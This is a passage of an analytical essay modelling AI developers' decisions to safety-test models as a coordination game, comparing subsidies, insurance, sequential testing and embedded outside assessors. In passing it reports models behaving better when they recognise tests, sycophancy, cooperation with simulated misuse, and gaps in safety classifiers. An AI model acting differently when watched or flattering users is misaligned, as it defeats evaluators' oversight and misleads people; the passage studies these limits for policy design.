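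A bare promise of compensation would be weaker, because the government would owe the money only when some developers had skipped testing. That is when the policy would look like a failure and be hardest to defend. Suppose developers are sure they will receive the payment of 23 but think there is only an even chance that the government will pay the compensation. Under the uniform belief, the threshold then rises from 2 to 17. To bring it back to 2, the regulator would have to raise the certain payment from 23 to 38, which would still cost only 152 when everyone tests.

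Inaccurate signals also mean that the government will sometimes have to pay compensation. If the signals have a standard deviation of 5 and the true danger is 2, each developer has a 50% chance of testing, and the expected compensation is 60. If the true danger is 12, the expected compensation falls to about 5.

Two developers couldn't profit by agreeing that one will skip its test so that the other collects compensation. The tester loses 25 to the skipper but receives only 20 in compensation, and the skipper would have done better by testing if the danger is above 2. Proving that a rival skipped its test is a harder problem for the regulator, because the rival will probably say that it tested quickly.

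Heijmans also designs a version in which the payments always balance, so the government neither pays nor receives anything overall. In the example, each developer that skips testing could pay about 17.67 to each one that tests. A developer that tests then receives this sum from every rival that skips and avoids paying it to every rival that tests. With three rivals, its gain from testing rises by 53 whatever they do, just as under the equal subsidy, so the threshold is again 2. If all four skip testing a harmless model, they owe nothing, unlike under a penalty of 53 paid to the government. The obstacles are more likely to be legal, since a government would have to make companies compensate their direct competitors.

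### Insurance that most developers decline

A regulator can reduce its payments further by charging for the insurance. Shen and Zou (2018), in *Intervention with Screening in Global Games*, study investors whose projects succeed only if enough of them invest. A government offers each investor an optional subsidy in advance, in return for a tax if the project succeeds.

Suppose investing costs 60 and success is worth 100. Without the programme, an investor needs to believe that the chance of success is at least 60%. If the government offers a subsidy of 50 in return for a tax of 60 on success, investing costs 10 and success is worth 40, so a 25% chance is enough. An investor that puts the chance above 83% declines the offer, since it expects to pay more in tax than it would receive in subsidy. So only investors that put the chance between 25% and 83% join. Their investment makes success more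 likely, and everyone knows they will invest, which encourages others to do the same. As signals become more accurate, the group that joins shrinks towards zero, and so does the expected cost to the government.

The regulator could charge AI developers 3 for insurance that pays 20 for each rival that skips testing, and still pay the subsidy of 23 for every test. This would raise the threshold from 2 to 5. A developer would buy the insurance only if it thought each rival had more than a 5% chance of skipping. If signals have a standard deviation of 5, developers with signals between 5 and about 17 would buy it, and those with higher signals would test without it.

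Unlike Sákovics and Steiner's planner, the regulator doesn't need to know which developers are influential, because the ones in doubt identify themselves. Another advantage, according to Shen and Zou, is that only the insured have less incentive to do the job properly. The same might apply to testing if developers with a guarantee took less care over it. But Shen and Zou's result that costs vanish holds for a very large number of investors with very accurate signals. With four developers and poor evidence, all four could easily want the insurance.

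### Testing in turn

Suppose the danger is 5, the regulator pays 23 for each test, and developers A, B, C and D decide in that order whether to test. Each can verify what the earlier ones did. If A, B and C have all tested, D gains 3 by testing too. If any of them has skipped, D would lose 17 by testing, so it skips.

C can foresee this. If A and B have tested, C gets 18 by testing, because D will then test too. If C skips, D will also skip, and C gets 10, which is 5 from each of the two rivals that tested. B gets 18 if it tests and 5 if it skips, while A gets 18 if it tests and nothing if it skips. All four therefore test, and the same reasoning holds at any danger above 2. The regulator pays 92, the same as with the guarantee.

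The regulator no longer needs to pay each developer 30 for strategic uncertainty, because no developer has to test without knowing how its rivals will respond. In the example, a system that let developers verify each other's tests would be worth up to 120 for each round of releases. Moving in turn also makes it less tempting to undercut a rival, since an early developer that skips testing causes the later ones to skip it too. A regulator willing to pay unequal sums could pay as little as 8 to A, 13 to B, 18 to C and 23 to D, or 62 in all. The developer that moves last gets the most, which is the reverse of divide and conquer.

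Real tests take weeks, so D might have to wait months for its turn. The developers could avoid this by signing binding commitments in turn and then testing at the same time. Each would need to be sure that a rival couldn't quietly release its model after signing, which is a stricter requirement than publishing test results afterwards. Private signals create another difficulty when the danger is near the threshold. If D's own tests suggest a danger below 2, it may skip testing even though the others have tested, and A has to allow for this when it goes first. But D also learns from the others' decisions that their evidence was more worrying than its own.

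Some experimental evidence supports moving in turn. Gong and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Hess, Holt and Smith of a game about protecting against shared risks. Players often failed to coordinate when they chose at the same time, and coordinated better when they chose in sequence.

### A developer outside the scheme

A regulator may have no power over one of the developers, perhaps because it is in another country. Jensen and colleagues point out that governments may have an incentive to regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals. Suppose D is outside the scheme and always skips. At most two rivals of any other developer can now test, so under the uniform belief the expected number falls from 1.5 to 1. The equal subsidy for a threshold of 2 becomes

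**85 − 2 − 20 = 63**

When one developer stays outside the scheme, the regulator pays the other three 63 each, or 189 for three tested models instead of 212 for four. If it keeps the subsidy at 53, the three developers test only when the danger is above 12. Each further developer that stays outside raises the subsidy needed per participant by another 10, so two remaining participants would need 73 each. With three participants, a divide-and-conquer scheme pays A, B and C 83, 63 and 43, which also adds up to 189.

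Verification still saves money, but less than before. If the three developers choose in turn and can see each other test, each needs a subsidy of 43, or 129 in total. That is 20 more per developer than when D took part, because they are now certain to lose customers to D. A guarantee that compensates them for each rival that skips testing also costs 129, because it always has to pay out for D.

These figures assume that the regulator still wants a threshold of 2. Each test now costs a developer 25 in business lost to D, but D gains only 5. If the other 20 is a real loss to society and not a discount for customers, testing is worthwhile only when the danger is above 6, and the subsidy falls to 59. The example also ignores any harm from customers moving from a tested model to D's untested one.

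The assumption that D always skips testing may be too pessimistic. If D has the same payoffs as the others but receives no subsidy, it can be confident that they will test at any danger well above 2. It then gains x − 25 by joining them, so it tests above 25. Without any policy, it would have tested only above 55. Heijmans's formula for unequal targets gives the same answer, a subsidy of 63 for three players with a target of 2 and nothing for a fourth with a target of 25. A national subsidy could therefore lead a foreign competitor to test its more dangerous models without the regulator paying it anything. For this to happen, D must be able to see that the others are testing, and must face similar lawsuits and lost customers if its model causes harm.

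### Equal and unequal subsidies in the laboratory

In experiments, players respond better to subsidies spread across the group than to less evenly spread subsidies with the same total. The most direct comparison is the Heijmans and Suetens study mentioned earlier, in which risk-dominance subsidies did better than divide and conquer. The cheapest schemes of the two kinds cost the same, as in the example, and differ only in how they distribute the money.

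Shafran had found something similar with 95 students, most of them in groups of seven. In each round a player could lose 24 cents and could pay 4 cents to reduce the risk, and the payment reduced it by more when others paid too. Some groups received a subsidy of 2 cents for every player who bought protection. In others, Shafran assumed that two members had full subsidies and always bought protection, so only five people played. Over 15 rounds, the equal subsidy raised the share buying protection by about 26 percentage points. Full subsidies for two members raised it by between 6 and 9 points among the other five, an effect that wasn't always statistically significant.

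The uniform belief predicts this pattern. Under Shafran's payoffs, a player with that belief does better by buying protection when there is an equal subsidy, but not in the original game or when two others are sure to be protected. Fully subsidizing two players was also not enough for divide and conquer to work, because buying protection was worthwhile for a player only if at least three of the other four bought it.

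The two policies cost almost the same, however. The equal subsidy cost $6.58 for 329 decisions to buy protection, and the full subsidies cost $6.00 for 312, including the 150 that Shafran assumed. Compared with the unsubsidised groups, each additional decision cost about 5 cents under either policy. Counting the assumed decisions favours the full subsidies somewhat, since real people don't always choose the option that a subsidy makes best for them.

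In Gong and colleagues' experiment, players sometimes didn't buy protection even when it was their best choice. The 288 participants played the six-player protection game described earlier for 20 rounds, and in some groups two members could buy protection for 10 instead of 32. Buying at that price was best for them whatever the others did, but they did so only 91% of the time. A similar failure rate would weaken divide and conquer among AI developers. If D thought that each rival had a 91% chance of testing, it would start testing at its cost of 23 only above a danger of about 7, instead of 2.

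Subsidising two players out of six still raised the average share buying protection from 71% to 79% when breaches happened at random. By the last five rounds, at least five members usually bought protection in 6 of the 12 subsidised groups, compared with 2 of the 10 unsubsidised groups. In another version, where players lost the expected amount for certain, the average share rose from 64% to 74%, but only 5 of the 13 subsidised groups reached that level of protection, compared with 7 of the 13 unsubsidised ones. The subsidy did keep groups away from the worst outcome, where hardly anyone buys protection. Across both versions, subsidised groups had total payoffs about 7% higher after deducting the subsidy.

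The published study, *The Role of Subsidies in Coordination Games with Interconnected Risk* (Gong, Heal and colleagues, 2014), reports that when two players were subsidised, the unsubsidised players became more optimistic about the others and bought protection more often. Strictly, two subsidies shouldn't have been enough, because the unsubsidised players needed four protected opponents before protection was worth its price. The change in their expectations was modest, about 0.3 of a player out of five in the earlier draft, and most groups never settled into a pattern where everyone bought protection or no one did.

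The participants then played another 20 rounds without the subsidy. The share buying protection stayed at 79% when breaches were random, but fell from 74% to 68% when losses were certain. In a survey afterwards, 43% of players whose losses were certain thought the lower price was the only reason to buy protection, compared with 22% of those facing random breaches. Gong and colleagues suggest that a subsidy can crowd out other reasons for cooperating, and that people facing uncertainty are more inclined to keep doing what they were doing.

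Accidents with AI models are more like random breaches than certain losses, so a temporary subsidy for testing might have a lasting effect. But developers have much more money at stake than these players, and their rivals change from one generation of models to the next. A regulator that ended the subsidy after a few rounds would also want to check that developers were still testing thoroughly, since they could avoid most of the delay by shortening the tests.

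## What developers know about a model's danger before release

All these subsidies work by lowering how worrying a signal must be before a developer tests. This requires that developers have some evidence of the danger before testing, and that a more worrying signal gives them more reason to test. Neither condition obviously holds for AI models, since the point of a test is to find out about the danger.

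### Evidence that comes before the test

A developer with a finished model already knows a good deal about it before deciding whether to run further tests. That knowledge is its private signal, which can't include the results of those tests. The developer can compare the model with the trend in earlier models, which have become more capable as developers used more computing power to train them. It knows what testers found in its previous model. It also has scores from checks during training, and its own staff may already be using the model.

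This kind of evidence can supply most of a safety assessment. When METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on trends, its knowledge of earlier models, and information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR's own tests, run over 10 business days, only supplemented this evidence. Anthropic could therefore have formed much the same view of the danger without METR's tests, as the theory requires.

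Research ability may be unusually easy to predict, because it tends to improve steadily from one model to the next. Trends are probably a poorer guide to how a model is inclined to behave. Some dangerous behaviour also appears before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A decision made just before release comes too late to prevent such dangers, whatever the developer's signal shows.

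Benchmarks measure what a model can do, whereas x in the example is the money that testing would save the developer. To estimate x, the developer also has to guess how people will misuse the model and how much courts will make it pay. Two developers with identical test scores could guess differently. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate such guesses are, but the error in a developer's signal of x must usually be larger than the error in its technical evidence.

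### When a test is worth less for a more dangerous model

Suppose that a model is either safe or unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model without protection costs its developer 100, while safeguards that remove the risk cost 40. (These figures are illustrative and separate from those for the four developers.) If the chance that the model is unsafe is p, a developer that doesn't test can release the model as it is, at an expected cost of 100p, or add safeguards for 40. With a perfect test, it pays for safeguards only when the model is unsafe, at an expected cost of 40p. The test is worth the difference between this and the cheaper of the other two options:

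**min(100p, 40) − 40p**

| Chance that the model is unsafe | Expected cost of releasing it as it is | Cost of safeguards without a test | Expected cost of testing, then safeguards if needed | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 40 | 38 | 2 |

The value of a test rises until the chance of danger reaches 40% and falls after that. Below 40%, a developer without a test would release the model unprotected, so the test can prevent an accident. Above 40%, the developer would add safeguards anyway. The test can then only spare it unnecessary safeguards, and this becomes less likely as the chance of danger rises.

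A weaker test becomes worthless at a lower chance of danger. Suppose a test misses one unsafe model in five but never raises a false alarm. At a 40% chance of danger, it is still worth 19.2. At 80% it is worth nothing, because even after a clean result there is a 44% chance that the model is unsafe, and the developer would still add safeguards. Cheaper safeguards lower the chance of danger at which a test is worth most. If they cost 10 instead of 40, the value of a perfect test peaks at 9, when the chance of danger is 10%, and falls to 6 at a 40% chance.

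This conflicts with the assumption that the gain from testing never falls as the danger rises. Suppose the costs in the game are ten times higher, so that an unsafe release costs 1,000 and safeguards cost 400, and the four developers receive private signals of p, the chance of danger. Testing is worth more than 85, and so is dominant, when p is between about 14% and 79%. If the signals are accurate, the elimination argument can start from this range and work outwards in both directions until the test is worth 55. The developers would then test when p is between about 9% and 86%. There can still be a single equilibrium, but it has two thresholds instead of one. Above the upper threshold, every developer adds safeguards and skips the test.

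### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic came close to this when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, any model that could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons required stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them, but applied them anyway.

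Much of the evidence behind that choice predated the model. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, but it thought that a model in the near future might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing them. The safeguards included classifiers (programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones) and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Running the classifiers added only moderate computing costs, which were low compared with the harm they might prevent.

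The policy required the stronger protections both for a model that had reached the danger threshold and for one that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Under such a rule, a developer with a poor test has to add safeguards to a model that a better test might have cleared. A test is then worth running only if it has a reasonable chance of clearing the model.

Anthropic skipped only part of the testing for Opus 4, however. It tested the model enough to rule out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3, and it also tested the safeguards. It chose to release Opus 4 before determining whether the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, but said it would keep evaluating the model and might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

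### Holding the model back until it is fixed

The falling value of a test is a problem only if developers can protect a model without testing it. The four developers in the main example can only hold a model back until they have tested it and fixed any fault, or release it as it is. With the costs in the table, holding it back saves 100p − 40p = 60p. This is 6, 24, 48 and 57 at the four levels of danger, so the gain rises with each level.

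Leaving out the third option doesn't stop real developers from taking it, so whether this is a fair simplification depends on how well untested safeguards work. Suppose that they fail with probability r, and that a developer that tests can find and repair any failure at no further cost. At high levels of danger, untested safeguards have an expected cost of 40 + 100rp, and testing is worth

**40 + (100r − 40)p**

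If r is 25%, the value of testing still falls at high levels of danger, but only slowly, from 28 at an 80% chance of danger to about 26 at 95%. If r is 40% or more, the value never falls. In general, it never falls if the failure rate of untested safeguards is at least their cost divided by the cost of an accident, so the condition is easier to meet when the possible accident is very large. If safeguards cost 40 and an accident costs 1,000, a failure rate of 4% is enough.

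Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks and downgraded its past assessment as a result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates how large such lapses can be. These cases don't establish a failure rate, but they are a reason not to treat an untested safeguard as equivalent to a tested one, particularly where the harm could be catastrophic.

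A regulator would therefore have to pay the subsidy only when a developer had dealt with the faults in its model, which is more valuable the more dangerous the model is. If the regulator paid for testing alone, a developer that was nearly certain its model was dangerous could run the test as a formality and release the model unfixed.

### How accurate the evidence is

Nobody observes a model's true danger, so nobody can check a developer's signal against it. The available evidence compares one estimate with another or describes the limits of the tests.

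Developers' knowledge is limited partly because models have become too good for the tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, but the model did too well. METR concluded, partly from trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had the same difficulty in its August risk report because, according to The Next Web, its clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains. A saturated test gives similar results for moderately dangerous and very dangerous models, so its errors are worst at the top of the range, where a regulator most wants developers to tell models apart.

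Models can also behave better when they recognise a test, which Apollo Research lists among the main limits of testing a finished model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. This makes a developer's signal understate the danger, rather than just adding noise. If every signal in the main example were 10 too low and nobody knew it, developers using a threshold of 55 would start testing only when the true danger reached 65.

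The most detailed outside check on a developer's assessment concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic treats this speed-up as a warning sign, since a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to prepare safeguards for each new level of ability. Its public report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version expressed less certainty. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought that describing the speed-up as about two would have informed readers better than describing it as below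 two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from the public evidence that they had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. As Cotra notes, Anthropic had said in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

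The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either figure. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Brinsa reports that they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Their estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other developers' models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

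If a developer's estimate of the danger were as uncertain, in relative terms, as those figures, an estimate of 50 in the example would be compatible with anything from about 33 to 75. That covers most of the range from 25 to 85 in which a developer's best choice depends on its rivals. The signals in the example are far more accurate, with a standard deviation of 5. Acceleration isn't the same as danger, and some dangers may be easier to measure. But few other assessments have had this much time and access, and it would be surprising if a developer's private guess about future lawsuits were much more precise.

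Developers don't seem to learn much about a model's danger by asking their staff. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

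Developers also decide what counts as dangerous. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds. One used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said that its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but the theory needs a scale of danger that means the same to every developer, and calling a model "below the threshold" doesn't provide one if each developer can move its own threshold.

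### Errors that developers share

The uniform belief depends on how developers' errors differ, not on how large they are, so it matters how much of the error is shared. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 12 and each developer adds a private error with a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate then typically misses the truth by 13, but two developers' estimates typically differ by only about 7, so the developers can agree fairly closely and all be badly wrong. Pooling the estimates would barely help, because the average of all four would still typically miss by about 12.3, compared with 6.5 if errors of the same size were independent.

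The shared part is probably large. Developers use many of the same public benchmarks, which saturate for all of them at about the same time. They train their models by similar methods, so if one company's model learns to recognise tests, its rivals' models probably do too. They also extrapolate from the same history of AI progress, so a break in the trend would surprise them all.

Forecasts of AI's effect on research suggest that people who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistake. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's published estimates rose within weeks, from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in that for a later Haiku model.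 METR then estimated 1.9 times after adding recent unreleased models. If 1.9 is right, all the earlier figures were too low, though the last rise also reflects new data.

Outside testers are another source that companies share. METR evaluated Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It has also worked with Amazon, and it acknowledges that these companies have given it access to models and free use of them. If METR's methods miss some kind of danger, they could miss it at all five. But a tester that has seen a fault at one company knows to look for it at the next. Sharing a tester therefore makes companies' errors more alike but may also make them smaller.

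Companies with different tests find different things. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on some of each other's released models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Most of the models from both companies were somewhat sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear. The exercise therefore found faults particular to one company's models and faults common to both. It covered only two companies and didn't measure how often they would have disagreed about whether a model was safe to release.

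Developers also deliberately keep evidence from each other. Their estimates of the danger can differ because each knows only its own training data, unreleased models and internal incidents. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition thus helps to keep signals private. A reasonable guess from the available evidence is that developers share much of their error about what current methods can detect, and differ more about the state of their own newest models.

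### Assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026, outside assessors have been working inside two leading developers. Anthropic was the first to give them broad access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like" access, so that the team could understand Anthropic's systems nearly as well as Anthropic does. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI followed in November with narrower pilots. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models.

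The table compares three of these arrangements.

| Assessor | Staff and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people on site | employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people for four months | limited access to models in training, evaluations and internal use | Apollo publishes reports and can explain the limits of its work |
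| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks from early December | a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Anthropic's new terms are clearly better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. It has given up the veto under the new agreement, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's November study, which began before the new agreement, shows how much redaction can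 matter, because readers learned its conclusions but had to take most of the best evidence on trust.

OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce for the work, which removes one possible source of bias. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI declined, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of Apollo's work.

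Apollo has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both found that the pilots fall short of this. Mowshowitz still welcomed them because OpenAI had let the assessors in voluntarily.

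In the testing game, these arrangements improve a developer's own signal more than they inform its rivals. An assessor who works alongside the staff can find problems during training, before the developer decides how long to hold the model back, while rivals find out later, if at all. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Transluce may study a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings go to the company and the board's safety committee, and it can't publish results about that model. So competitors learn nothing from Transluce about how dangerous such a model is while OpenAI is still deciding whether to release it.

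## Whether uniqueness survives large uncertainty about danger

Developers' estimates of danger probably have errors much larger than the standard deviation of 5 in the example. The proof that private signals leave a single equilibrium requires either accurate signals or very little prior knowledge of the danger. Large uncertainty therefore makes a single equilibrium more likely if it comes from a lack of public information, but less likely if it comes from inaccurate private signals.

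### The condition for a single equilibrium

Suppose that all four developers expect the same level of danger before they look at their own evidence, and that everyone knows this. The true danger is normally distributed around this public expectation with standard deviation t, and the error in each developer's private signal is normally distributed with standard deviation s. A developer's best estimate of the danger is a weighted average of the public expectation and its own signal, with more weight on the more accurate of the two.

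Morris and Shin work out when such a game has only one equilibrium. The formula is simplest if danger is rescaled so that the range with multiple equilibria, 25 to 85 in the example, runs from 0 to 1, which makes one new unit equal to 60 old ones. A developer's net gain from testing is then its estimate of the danger minus the share of its rivals it expects to skip testing.

Take a developer whose estimate is exactly at the threshold, κ. If κ is above the public expectation, y, the developer's own signal must have been more worrying still. It therefore suspects that its rivals saw something less worrying, and it expects more than half of them to skip. The expected share is Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where

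**γ = (s²/t⁴) × (s² + t²)/(s² + 2t²)**

and Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The number γ measures how quickly a developer's view of its rivals changes as its estimate moves away from the public expectation. At the threshold the developer is indifferent, so

**κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y))**

As κ increases, the left side rises at a rate of 1 and the right side at a rate of at most √(γ/2π). If γ is no more than 2π, or about 6.3, the two sides are equal at only one value of κ, and Morris and Shin prove that following this threshold is the only strategy that survives repeated elimination. If γ is larger, there are three thresholds for some public expectations.

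| Private error | Public uncertainty | In units of 60 | γ | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | s = 0.25, t = 0.5 | 0.56 | one |
| 15 | 15 | s = 0.25, t = 0.25 | 10.7 | can be several |
| 60 | 30 | s = 1, t = 0.5 | 13.3 | can be several |
| 120 | 60 | s = 2, t = 1 | 3.3 | one |

The figures for the developers are still illustrative. Halving the public uncertainty in the first row makes multiple equilibria possible, and so does quadrupling the private error. A developer with a worthless signal relies on the public expectation of the danger and knows that its rivals do too. This returns the developers to the original game, where they all knew the danger and could settle on either outcome.

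The last row has the worst signals in the table but still has a single equilibrium, because the public uncertainty has doubled along with the private error, and doubling both divides γ by four. The public uncertainty needed for a single equilibrium therefore grows more slowly than the private error. It is about 9.5 for a private error of 5, 17 for an error of 15 and 36 for an error of 60.

Weaker competition has the same effect as doubling both. If each testing rival added 10 to a developer's gain from testing instead of 20, the range with multiple equilibria would be 30 wide, and γ in the second row would fall from 10.7 to 2.7. Morris and Shin give a similar but rougher guarantee for other payoffs when there are many players. It holds more easily when players care more about the state of the world and less about what the others do.

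Even when γ is above 2π, several equilibria exist only if the public expectation is near the middle of the range. It must be between about 52 and 58 in the second row, and between about 51 and 59 in the third. But within those bands the equilibria differ widely. With a public expectation of 55, the developers in the second row might test whenever their estimates are above 30, or only when they are above 80. In the third row the two thresholds are 28 and 82, and the signals are so poor that estimates rarely fall below the first or rise above the second. So each developer would test about 98% of the time in one equilibrium and 2% of the time in the other.

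### Flat priors and estimates that never become extreme

With a flat prior, t is infinite and γ is zero, so the threshold is 55 however poor the signals are. Large errors in the private signals don't by themselves invalidate Heijmans's subsidy theorem either, provided the errors are symmetric.

The theorem still requires the dominance regions, and noise makes that requirement harder to meet. Heijmans assumes that the true state can lie beyond each boundary by at least the largest possible error. With the subsidy of 53, testing is dominant above a danger of 32 and skipping is dominant below −28. If signals can be wrong by up to 40, the possible values of danger must extend at least from −68 to 72. A danger of 72 seems plausible, but a danger of −68 means that testing would harm the developer by 68 before counting its cost, which is hard to imagine. As before, without the lower region the regulator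 loses only the guarantee that developers will skip needless tests.

Weak signals can also keep every developer's estimate out of the dominance regions, even when the danger itself is always inside one. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be 20 or 100, and each developer gets an "alarming" or "reassuring" signal that is right 60% of the time. If the developers knew the danger, they would have a dominant choice at either level. But a developer with an alarming signal estimates the danger at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and one with a reassuring signal estimates it at 52. Both estimates lie between 25 and 85, so no developer has a dominant choice and elimination can't begin. Regardless of the signals, everyone testing is an equilibrium, and so is everyone skipping.

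Better tests would help, since an alarmed developer's estimate passes 85 once the tests are right more than about 81% of the time. A subsidy slightly above 17 can have the same effect, because an alarmed developer then gains by testing even if it tests alone. A reassured developer then expects at least 1.44 of its rivals to be alarmed and to test, which is enough to make it test too. Universal testing becomes the only equilibrium, with a subsidy about a third the size of the payment of 53.

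### The subsidy when signals are poor

The payment of 53 assumes that a developer at the threshold expects half of its rivals to skip. When signals are inaccurate and the prior isn't flat, it expects a different share, and the right subsidy changes with it. From Morris and Shin's equation, the subsidy for a target threshold is

**25 − target + 60 × (the share of rivals expected to skip)**

In the first row of the table, the private error is 15 and the public uncertainty is 30. If the target is a danger of 25, the bottom of the range with multiple equilibria, the subsidy under the uniform belief is 30, or 0.5 in units of 60. It falls to about 0.35, or 21, if the public expectation is 55, and rises to 0.65, or 39, if the public expectation is −5. When the public expectation is above the target, a developer whose estimate is at the target has had an unusually reassuring signal. It assumes that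 its rivals are more worried than it is and will probably test, so it needs a smaller subsidy.

The regulator's original target of 2 is so low that the public expectation will usually exceed it. The next table gives the subsidy per developer for that target.

| Public expectation | Uniform belief | Private error 15, public uncertainty 30 | Private error 120, public uncertainty 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
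| 10 | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| 30 | 53 | 45 | 35 |
| 55 | 53 | 38 | 26 |

These targets apply to a developer's estimate, whereas Heijmans sets the target in terms of the developer's signal. The two are practically the same when signals are accurate. But with a private error of 15, public uncertainty of 30 and a public expectation of 55, a developer with a signal of 2 has an estimate of about 13, and a subsidy of only 30 is enough to get it to test.

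Poor signals can thus make the policy cheaper, but they make it harder to design. Heijmans's regulator then needs to know what developers expected beforehand and how their errors are distributed, neither of which it needs to know when signals are accurate. If it pays 38 because it thinks the developers expect a danger of 55, but they actually expect 10, they will test only when their estimates are above about 20.

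When γ is above 2π, the regulator also loses fine control over the threshold. In the second row of the first table, where private error and public uncertainty are both 15, suppose the public expectation is 55. Without a subsidy, there are equilibria with thresholds of 30 and 80, and an unstable one at 55. A subsidy of 3 is enough to leave a single equilibrium, with a threshold of about 25, but no equal subsidy would make a threshold of 40 the only equilibrium. To leave only the low-threshold equilibrium, the public expectation plus the subsidy has to exceed about 58. If developers expect a danger of 30, a subsidy of 28 brings the threshold down to about 0, while one of 25 still allows an equilibrium with a much higher threshold.

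### Equal and unequal payments when signals are poor

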